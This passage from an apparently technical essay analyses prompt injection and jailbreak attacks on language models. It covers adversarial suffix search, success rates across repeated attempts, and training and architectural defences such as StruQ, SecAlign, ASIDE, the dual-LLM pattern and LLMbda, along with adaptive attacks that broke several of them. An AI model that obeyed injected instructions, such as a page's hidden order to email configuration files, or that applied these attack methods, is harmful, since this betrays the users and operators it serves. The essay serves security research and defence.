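A different question is whether any suitable string exists, however rare it is. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with inputs, has a name for this. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, call an output reachable from a given text if some added prompt makes the model produce it. If R<sub>k</sub>(x) is the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can produce when combined with the text x, a model is "k-ε controllable" on a dataset of texts x and desired outputs y when

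$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\bigl[y\notin R_k(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

Bhargava and colleagues used GCG and similar methods to search for prompts that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, none of which is recent. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they could force the token that actually came next in the passage at least 97% of the time, and a token from the 75 the model originally ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could force even some of the least likely tokens.

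These are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. They also don't measure p. The 97% is a share of passages and target tokens, and a target counts as reachable if a single prompt works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>45</sup> prompts of exactly ten tokens, and the target would count the same whether one of them worked or half of them did.

High reachability is still a bad sign, because a control decision often depends on one early token, such as the first token of a refusal or a tool call. But these experiments used ordinary encyclopaedia text, so they didn't measure how hard it is to force a token that safety training has made unlikely after a harmful request. Forcing one token also doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the rest of a tool call.

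### What repeated attempts add

Real attackers fall between the two extremes of one random string and an unlimited search, because they can usually try several times. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Attempts are rarely independent in this sense, since some targets are easier than others. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the success rate per attempt on target i, with an average of p over all targets. The expression above bends downwards as a function of p, so its average over unequal targets is lower than its value at the average:

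$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr]\le 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In the extreme case, every attempt works on the same 5% of targets and fails on the rest, so the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred.

In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generative model on 1,686 GCG suffixes that researchers had found on three open models. It produces new suffixes almost instantly, without taking the request as input. They added these suffixes to 100 harmful requests for Llama 2 13B, which wasn't one of the three, and counted a request as broken if any of its suffixes worked. The last column shows the share of requests that would be broken if each attempt independently had a 5% chance of working.

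| Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The comparison is rough because the first row comes from only 100 attempts, so the true rate for one suffix could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. But the observed rates start close to what independent attempts would produce and then drop below it, as they would if a few requests were much harder than the others. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, trying 100 suffixes per request succeeded on 45% of requests. Independent attempts would need a success rate of only about 0.6% each to reach 45%.

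Working suffixes are fairly common under this distribution, at about one in 20 for Llama 2 13B. The distribution is narrow because the generator learned to imitate strings that had already worked. Rajput and Subramanyam prove that the generator's average success rate differs from that of the original suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The result is correct but guarantees little about new suffixes. If the generator mostly produces strings outside its training set, the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows any success rate. If it mostly copies the training set, the bound is tight, but the success comes from the original search.

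### Attempts against a frontier model

Current frontier models have much lower rates for a single attempt. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the reported attack success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and every target equally vulnerable, the second figure would be

$$1-(1-0.002)^{15}\approx 3.0\%.$$

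Rounding doesn't quite explain the difference. Even if the single-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, independent attempts would give 2.2%. Chance could explain the difference if the benchmark is small. Otherwise, successes probably cluster on certain targets. If they clustered completely, the rate would have stayed at 0.2%, so the reported figure is closer to what independence predicts.

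Both figures fit a simple clustered pattern in which 3.3% of the targets are vulnerable, each attempt on those succeeds 6% of the time, and attempts on the rest always fail. Other patterns fit equally well, and the differences matter for predicting what a more persistent attacker could do. With 100 attempts, the success rate would be 18% if attempts were independent, but it would level off at 3.3% under the clustered pattern. Results from 15 attempts can't show which prediction is better, so a company gives much more useful information when it reports rates for larger numbers of attempts.

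The success rate also depends on where the attempts come from. If a benchmark draws them from a fixed set of attacks, its success rate can't exceed the share of targets on which at least one attack in the set works, however many times the test runs. That ceiling doesn't apply to attacks outside the set. A fixed set is good for comparing models, provided that developers haven't trained on it, but the 0.2% is the rate for Claude Opus 5 against those particular attacks. It doesn't measure the rate for ordinary web pages, which would presumably be far lower, or for an attacker who studies this model and adjusts.

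Attackers who adjust their attacks can succeed more often than they would if their attempts were independent. For example, the self-revising injections of Hofer and colleagues succeeded on GPT-5 about 5% of the time with one attempt and about 30% with four. If each of the four attempts had succeeded 5% of the time, together they could have broken at most 20% of cases, even if no two worked on the same case. Some of the four must therefore have been more effective than the single attempt, and extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have made GPT-5 look safer than it was.

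## What training the boundary achieves

Developers try to make injections succeed less often by training models on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. *PIPETTE* (2026) lists four training signals that researchers have used: correct answers to copy, pairs of better and worse answers, the outputs of a teacher model that sees the data without the injection, and rewards for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. All four change a model's weights but not its architecture.

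### Correct answers to copy

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) changed both the input format and the training. Their software keeps the developer's instruction separate from the data and marks each with delimiters made of reserved tokens. A filter first deletes any text in the data that would become one of these tokens. It repeats until nothing is left to delete, because deleting one forged delimiter can join the text on either side into another.

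An outsider therefore can't forge the exact delimiters. But the model has to learn to rely on them, and Ye and colleagues' role probes suggest that style can outweigh such markers.

Chen, Piet and colleagues trained the model on a public collection of instructions with answers. They kept half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished its task. They did not change examples without data. They always trained the model to give the answer to the developer's instruction, using the loss −log p(y<sub>w</sub> | x), where x is the input and y<sub>w</sub> is that answer.

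Chen, Piet and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with StruQ and tested them on 208 examples, mostly with one injected command, to print a particular word. Handwritten attacks worked up to 96% of the time on models trained without injections, but at most 2% of the time with StruQ. When another language model tailored the attacks to each example, StruQ cut their success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. GCG, the gradient-guided search behind the 2023 suffixes, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The researchers say that StruQ is not yet fully secure.

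### Better and worse answers

StruQ trains a model to make the right answer more likely, but its loss doesn't directly penalize the answer the attacker wants. That answer can stay likely because a language model has many other possible answers, whose probabilities can fall instead. In a classifier with only two labels, raising the probability of one would lower the probability of the other.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore used preference optimisation. They again inserted an instruction from another example, so they already had both answers they needed. The answer to the developer's instruction is the better one, y<sub>w</sub>, and the answer to the inserted instruction is the worse one, y<sub>l</sub>. Nobody has to write attacks or judge answers by hand. The loss is

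$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, π<sub>ref</sub> is a copy of it from before this training, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments) and σ(m) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). The two models start out identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training lowers the worse answer's log-probability by 100 and leaves the better answer's unchanged, the bracket rises to 10 and the loss falls almost to zero.

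The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 89% of the time on the original Mistral 7B Instruct and 97% on Llama 3 8B Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign's training had included no attacks of this kind, so the result looked like good evidence that the training generalises.

The injections in SecAlign's training were weak, however. Adversarial training for image classifiers, the model for this work, solves a harder problem:

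$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)}\left[\max_{x\in C(\hat x)}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)\right].$$

For each original example x̂, the inner step looks for the permitted change that the current model handles worst. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model handles that change better. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced the inner search with injections prepared before training, because searching during training would have taken too long.

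### Rewards and an attacker that keeps up

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, the company's ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages. Each training task contains an instruction from a high-ranking role, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message and a short program that checks the answer. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a PIN.

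An attacking language model fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, checks whether the answer broke the rule, and revises the message, repeating this until it ends the search or runs out of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

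A model could score well on such tasks by refusing whenever it saw a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these tasks, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

With all the tasks, average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. These are some of the individual results:

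| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

Scores on science and mathematics tests stayed about the same. Most of the robustness benchmarks test conflicts between the user's instructions and those of the system or developer, so the average reflects how well the model obeys the right role more than how well it ignores instructions in a web page.

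Attackers still sometimes succeeded against the trained model, despite its perfect score on OpenAI's fixed set. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks, offering bonuses for success and letting them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate started low and kept climbing.

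### What adaptive tests found

The gap between fixed and adaptive test results is much larger for StruQ and SecAlign. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the original evaluations relied mainly on one injected command. They tested both defences on Llama 3 8B Instruct with many tasks, using a standard optimised attack and a version adapted to the defences. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model carried out the attacker's task.

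| User's and attacker's tasks | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of language task | Standard | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Seven kinds of language task | Adapted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Standard | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Adapted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The samples were small (50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the multiple-choice questions), but the differences from SecAlign's original 8% are far too large to be due to chance.

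Jia and colleagues also disputed the claim that the defences barely reduce usefulness. The original evaluations had compared answers with those of a much older model, which both defended and undefended models beat easily. Compared directly with undefended Llama 3, the StruQ version gave the better answer only 21.6% of the time and the SecAlign version 36.4%. On the language tasks, average performance dropped from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

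Other teams broke the same defences independently. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of up to 70%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign, while their adaptive attack reached 96%.

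Like the suffix results, these figures don't estimate the success rate on ordinary web pages, because they are for text that attackers found by search. Some of the attackers also had the model's weights and knew the full prompt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave theirs a large computing budget.

### Why a fixed test set overstates security

An attacker needs only one attack that works and can choose it after seeing the defence. Let F be the attacks in a fixed test, and let A be all the attacks that an attacker could find with a given budget, including those in F. If s(a) is 1 when attack a succeeds on a particular target and 0 when it fails, then

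$$\max_{a\in F}s(a)\le\max_{a\in A}s(a).$$

The fixed test can therefore only underestimate the attacker's success. Reporting the average over F instead of the maximum lowers the figure further. These underestimates matter because F is rarely a good sample of A. Its attacks are usually ones that worked on earlier models, and developers train against similar ones. Training can greatly lower the success rate on F without lowering it for much of A.

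Results for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on an earlier version of the instruction hierarchy, depended heavily on the test. In the SecAlign evaluation, which used a single injected command, attacks succeeded 1% of the time. Jia and colleagues used varied tasks and measured scores of 0.68 and 0.75 with only handwritten attacks. The way each test presented the data to the model may explain part of the gap.

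Pandya and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often when the attacker was allowed more text, and someone who controls a web page has no strict limit on its length. A model can therefore look secure in a test that allows only short attacks, even if slightly longer ones would break it.

Even a test that uses the best attack known at the time can become outdated. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers give their testers more access than any real attacker would have. With such access, they raised attack success rates to as high as 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign. They then showed that attackers without this access could exploit the same weaknesses.

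*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that frontier models and the best defences remain vulnerable to adaptive injections, and warns that tests with weak attacking models can miss this vulnerability.

### Training against stronger attacks

Training may still be useful even though StruQ and SecAlign failed. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to the reference model in its loss. This reference is the undefended model given the injected input, so it favours the attacker's answer from the start.

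Suppose the undefended model gives the right answer a log-probability of −50 and the attacker's answer −5. If training makes the two answers equally likely, the bracketed term in the loss is 4.5 and the loss is only 0.01. Further training then changes the model little, even though it is still as likely to give the attacker's answer as the right one.

SecPO instead calculates the reference probabilities from the same input without the injection. On that input, the undefended model might give the right answer a log-probability of −20 and the attacker's answer −80. If the trained model finds the two answers equally likely, the bracket is −6 and the loss is about 6, so training keeps raising the probability of the right answer relative to the attacker's.

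Ideally, a model trained with this loss responds to an injected input as it would if the injection were deleted. This resembles Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test for noninterference, applied only to the attacker's addition rather than the whole document. During training, the developer knows which words to delete because the developer inserted them, but nobody identifies the injected words when the model is in use.

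Chen, Peng and colleagues also generated strong injections during training. They tested the resulting version of Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts per task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0%. The trained model showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability.

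Training alone produced this large improvement. But the attacker still succeeded on about one task in eleven, and the main tests excluded attackers with access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only against the kinds of attack searched for during training. Training the boundary may have the same limit.

### The finite-coverage lemma

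Any training run can include only finitely many injections. Pant and colleagues formalize this limit in a lemma about Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires texts with equivalent content to produce the same control probabilities.

Fix the trusted instructions s and an untrusted text u. Let [u] be the set of all texts equivalent to u, and let 𝒯 be the finite subset of [u] that appeared in training. The lemma assumes that [u] is infinite or grows faster than any polynomial, and that the architecture does not force the control probabilities to be equal across [u]. Then correct behaviour on 𝒯 does not by itself guarantee equal control probabilities on all of [u].

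These sets quickly become enormous. A 100-letter message in which each letter has one look-alike has 2<sup>100</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The proof uses a text u* that is in [u] but not in 𝒯. Training checked the model's output only on texts in 𝒯, and nothing in the architecture guarantees the same result for u*, so the output for u* might be different.

The lemma is right, but it isn't specific to language models. If a calculator program gets 1,000 sums right, it doesn't follow that it will get the next one right, or that it contains an error.

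### The impossibility theorem

Pant and colleagues' main theorem has three premises:

- Untrusted text enters the computation that determines control decisions.
- The model can identify the source of a text only from shared representations, which never reveal it perfectly.
- The sets of equivalent texts are infinite or vast, and only finite training, not the architecture, makes the model treat equivalent texts alike.

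The conclusion is that no mechanism working only within a model's shared computation can guarantee perfect Semantic-Faithful Control for all inputs. A corollary is that such models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection.

The first step of the proof is that any defence inside the model must rely on what the model has learned, since the source can't be recovered perfectly and the architecture enforces nothing. The lemma is then used to find a text u* that training did not cover. The conclusion is that the control probabilities for u and u* are unequal, on the grounds that the defence cannot guarantee they are equal.

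That inference is invalid. The lemma leaves the output for u* open, and an open output can still be correct.

A small counterexample shows the gap. Suppose two texts count as equivalent when they differ only in capitalization. A model gives each character an embedding with two parts, one for the letter and one for whether it is a capital, and uses the same embeddings for the developer's text and the stranger's. Suppose also that training happens to set to zero every weight that would carry the capitalization part to another position, including the template token where the model computes its decision.

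Changing the capitals never changes a control probability in any text, including texts that training never covered. This is true even though all three premises hold. First, the letters still affect the decision, so untrusted text enters the computation. Second, trusted and untrusted texts share letters, so a letter's embedding does not reveal its source. Third, only training produced the zeros, and the number of ways to capitalise a text doubles with each letter.

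Such weights are very unusual. Pant and colleagues make genericity assumptions that would rule them out, but state that the main theorem does not need those assumptions. The earlier argument from real-analytic functions does show that the probabilities are unequal for almost all weights, but it is a different proof. Neither proof shows that every model has an equivalent text that flips a decision.

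The premise about sources also establishes less than it seems to, because Semantic-Faithful Control requires a model to treat different encodings of a request alike, and a model can do that without knowing who wrote the request. The hypothetical assistant that obeyed every email satisfied the definition but had no protection against prompt injection. Even a valid proof about Semantic-Faithful Control would therefore need a further argument to apply to prompt injection.

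The theorem still implies that a developer cannot infer from training examples alone that a model will resist every injection. Pant and colleagues describe their result in much the same way, and say that imperfect defences remain useful. The theorem does not establish that every model with this architecture is breakable, but the adaptive tests do prove that the tested models with StruQ, SecAlign and several other trained defences are breakable.

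### Checking the weights instead of the examples

The lemma also does not rule out a guarantee based on the trained weights. The weights are fixed once training ends, so someone can try to prove that the resulting function has a given property for all inputs, as the zeros make possible in the counterexample.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) automatically checked programs in C-RASP, a small language designed to capture what transformers can compute. A typical program counts opening and closing brackets to check that they match. The researchers translated the programs into a language for which good checking tools already exist. These tools can establish, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same inputs, however long the inputs are. Learning and checking each benchmark program took at most 300 seconds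 in total.

A rule such as "capital letters never affect the decision" would fit this method, because a program follows the rule if converting its input to lower case never changes its answers. But the programs are tiny compared with a chat model, and Jiang and colleagues note that existing methods can translate only certain idealised transformers into such programs.

They also cite proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can settle every case. This doesn't rule out a proof for a particular model. If the input length is capped, there are finitely many inputs, so checking them all would settle the question in principle, though never in practice for a large model.

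A verifier would also need an exact definition of which texts are equivalent. Someone can write one for texts that differ only in capitalization or look-alike letters, but nobody has one for emails that make the same request in different words.

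## Building the boundary into the architecture

Besides training a model differently, developers can change its architecture to mark the source of text or block the text's influence. Marking gives the model reliable information about a token's source, but training still determines how the model uses that information. Blocking keeps certain text out of certain computations, regardless of what the model has learned.

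### Rotating the embeddings of data

ASIDE, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, marks data tokens by changing their embeddings. The application's software first labels each piece of text as an instruction or as data. An email client, for example, labels the user's request as an instruction and every email as data. The model looks up all tokens in the same table, then rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees by splitting each one into pairs of numbers and replacing each pair (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) with (−x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>).

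Suppose a word has the embedding (3, 1). It keeps this embedding in the user's request, but in an email it is rotated to (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between data tokens, so much of what the model learned in pretraining about how words relate still applies. The rotation depends only on the software's label, so nothing a stranger writes in an email can prevent it.

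Zverev and colleagues then trained the models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no deliberate injections. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same examples with the standard architecture, using reserved delimiters and a prompt to identify the data. The table gives SEP scores in percent. Separation measures how often a model ignores probes placed in the data, and utility measures how often it follows them when they are given as instructions.

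| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, standard | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The results for two other models are less clear. Mistral 7B's separation rose by 44.1 percentage points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to a brittle utility measure, since another test of answer quality showed no loss. Llama 3.1 8B's utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%.

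Injections also succeeded less often. Across all six models, the average success rate of one set of injections in emails, web pages and other text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the attacks from the StruQ evaluation, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, though the rate barely changed for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These were all fixed attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well ASIDE would resist an attacker who searches for text that works against it.

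One experiment shows that the models use the mark. In 1,000 SEP items with a probe in the data, Zverev and colleagues gave the probe's tokens their ordinary, unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed the probe almost twice as often. The text was identical in both conditions, so its style can't explain the difference.

Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, in which instructions and data are clearly distinct. An agent works through many steps, and someone would have to decide whether to label its notes about a page it has just processed as instructions or data.

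### Whether ASIDE escapes the impossibility theorem

Pant and colleagues write that ASIDE provides "exactly the non-forgeable, architecture-level separation" that their theorem calls for. They are right that outsiders can't forge the mark. A single token's embedding identifies its source without error, unless a rotated embedding happens to equal an ordinary one. The theorem assumes that shared representations never reveal the source perfectly, so it doesn't apply to ASIDE. This doesn't establish that ASIDE is secure.

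Their result on control-path exposure still applies. Let E(x<sub>j</sub>) be the ordinary embedding of the token at position j, and R the rotation. Leaving out normalisation and position, the attention sum in the first layer is

$$\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_j W_V E(x_j)+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_j W_V R\,E(x_j).$$

ASIDE's rotation changes the vectors in the untrusted part, but softmax still gives each of them a weight above zero. Pant and colleagues list three kinds of architecture that their theorem does not cover, and ASIDE is none of them: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally excludes untrusted positions from control computations, and policy engines outside the model. Pant and colleagues also require every layer to preserve the source tag, whereas ASIDE applies its rotation once, and later layers can keep or discard the information.

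ASIDE doesn't provide Semantic-Faithful Control either. That property requires a model to treat equivalent texts alike, but a rotation never makes two different vectors equal, so a request in plain letters and the same request in look-alike letters still have different embeddings. The rotation is also a fixed linear map, so the earlier argument from real-analytic functions should still apply, and the control probabilities should be unequal for almost all weights.

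ASIDE's first author has since described it more modestly. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) class it as a probabilistic defence, and they say adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated defences of this kind.

### Labels that reduce attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) go further in *Origin Is All You Need* with a "provenance-aware transformer". The application gives each token one of four labels: system, the assistant's own output, user (which includes other permitted content) or untrusted external text. The model then adds a learned vector for that label to the token's embedding. This part of the design marks the token, as ASIDE's rotation does.

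The label also changes attention directly. If r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> are the labels at positions i and j, the attention score becomes

$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+B_{r_i,r_j},$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is the query, k<sub>j</sub> is the key and d is their length. B is a table of 16 learned numbers that every layer and head shares. When the training on injections begins, an entry is strongly negative if an assistant or user token would attend to an untrusted one, and zero otherwise.

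Suppose an instruction has a score of 6 and a hostile word has a score of 8. Without the bias, the word gets 88% of the weight. A bias of −10 lowers its score to −2 and its weight to 0.03%. The attacker would have to raise the word's score by another 10 to get back to 88%.

System tokens have no such bias, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the system prompt always comes before any untrusted text. A closing template token labeled as system could therefore carry the page's content into the answer.

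Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with two attacks that use the model's weights to search for effective strings. The table compares attack success rates for the undefended model, the new architecture, and a standard model with the same fine-tuning.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Provenance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 50.71% | 3.19% | 1.44% |
| Neural Exec triggers | 48.44% | 19.69% | 1.56% |

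Fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the drop in GCG's success from 50.71% to 1.44%. The Neural Exec result is better evidence for the architecture, since about a fifth of those attacks still succeeded with fine-tuning alone.

The trained model depends heavily on the bias. With the bias switched off, attack success on injections like those in its training rose from 0.69% to 72.04%, even though the labels were still present. The original, undefended model's rate was 32.50%. The trained model had learned with the bias on and may never have needed to use the labels in any other way, so this result doesn't prove that marks are useless. ASIDE is a fairer test of marking alone.

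### The claim about gradients

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the attacker having no gradient signal that can change a token's source label. It's true that the attacker has no such signal, because the software sets the label regardless of wording. But the attacker only needs to change the model's output, which still depends on the untrusted tokens as long as their weights are above zero.

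In the example with the hostile word, a small increase in the word's score raises its weight by about 0.1 per unit without the bias and about 0.0003 per unit with it. This smaller gradient can still show which changes help most, unless rounding reduces it to zero. A search that fails because the gradient is too small doesn't prove that no effective suffix exists.

A more serious problem is deciding which text should get the untrusted label. In the training examples, Zhang and colleagues inserted an injection into a harmless text, then gave the injection the untrusted label and the rest the user label. The model could therefore always give the right answer while ignoring every untrusted token.

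Software that fetches the council page can't label it this way, because it would have to know which sentences are the attack. If it labels the whole page as untrusted, the bias suppresses the £52 along with the hidden instructions, and if it labels the page as permitted content, the bias suppresses neither. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content labelled untrusted as strongly as it suppresses an injection. They measured usefulness on ordinary requests, where the modified Llama 3 8B did about as well as the original model, but this doesn't show how well it would summarise an untrusted page.

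An infinitely negative bias would block the page completely, so the assistant couldn't read the price. The difficulty is that the same hidden states have to produce both the summary and any tool calls.

### A planner that never reads the page

In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which can't call tools. The two can be copies of the same model, as long as each has its own conversation.

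Suppose the user wants a reminder for bin day. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the council page, uses the quarantined model to extract the next collection date, stores the answer in a variable and creates a reminder with it. The page's hidden instruction to email the configuration files never reaches the privileged model. The quarantined model might follow it, but it can only return a wrong answer.

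The program also has to track where each value came from, or the answer could end up somewhere dangerous, such as the recipient field of a payment. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language that does this tracking. Every value carries a label, and anything a program computes from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Conversations carry labels too, so once a program has sent the council page to a model, it treats everything the model returns in that conversation as untrusted, including any code. Sensitive tools can check the labels and refuse untrusted inputs.

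Tracking labels correctly is difficult. CaMeL, an earlier system of this kind, raises a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a new value. Garby and colleagues show that a program can use skipped assignments to copy a secret into a variable still labeled public. To rule out such leaks, they proved a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs that generate and run new code, and checked the proof by computer.

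### The form of noninterference that holds

Goguen and Meseguer's definition requires that an outsider's input not affect the protected output. LLMbda's version has to allow for randomness in the model's answers and for programs that don't run to completion, for example because a label check stops them.

Run one program with two different web pages, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of its possible trusted results, meaning everything about the outcome that carries a trusted label. The totals may be less than 1, because the program may not finish. Garby and colleagues prove that there is always a single set of probabilities ω such that, for every result q,

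$$\mu(q)\le\omega(q),\qquad \nu(q)\le\omega(q),\qquad \sum_q\omega(q)\le 1.$$

For example, suppose the trusted result is "yes" or "no". With one page the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, and with the other they are 0.5 and 0.4, so the program fails to finish 10% of the time in both cases. The larger probability for each result, 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", add up to 1, so the theorem allows this difference. If the program always finished, μ and ν would each add up to 1, so both would have to equal ω and the page couldn't affect the trusted result. In general, the total variation distance between μ and ν can't exceed the average probability of not finishing.

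The proof holds even if the page controls everything the quarantined model writes, so it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, and attention weights and adversarial suffixes make no difference. But it assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

Some tasks are impossible under these rules. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill described in a file, the payment details must come from untrusted text. LLMbda therefore lets a program relabel a value as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. They prove that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but it still lets untrusted text affect trusted results.

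On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent built in LLMbda succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. About two thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist, because the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus resisted every attack but completed 30 of 48 harmless runs, compared with 36 with endorsement.

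### What it costs in a browser

A browser is harder to secure, because one page can mix the owner's text with strangers' comments and a click can do almost anything. In SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, the owners of trusted websites label the parts of their pages, and everything from other sites counts as untrusted. The software replaces untrusted or confidential text with placeholders, and the agent can send the hidden text to a quarantined model or reveal it. After revealing untrusted text, the agent needs the user's approval to click or submit a form on a trusted site, where the user may have an account.

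Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 56 attacks and 56 harmless tasks. In most of the attacks, they replaced the main model's output with the attacker's chosen actions as soon as the model received the injected text, which made the test harder than a real attack. None of the attacks succeeded. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that each model completed, calculated from separate results for two groups of tasks.

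| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 82.2 |

SPIDES helped Claude Opus 5.5 partly by hiding text that involved passwords or phishing messages, which avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters. Three of the other models lost 5 to 11 percentage points.

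Completed tasks needed 1.84 approvals on average, and the estimated cost per task was $0.37–1.42, compared with $0.17–0.66 without a defence. The evaluation assumed a user who always recognises a dangerous request, but real users will sometimes approve one, especially if they see several requests a day. Website owners would also have to add the labels and keep them accurate.

### What labels leave unprotected

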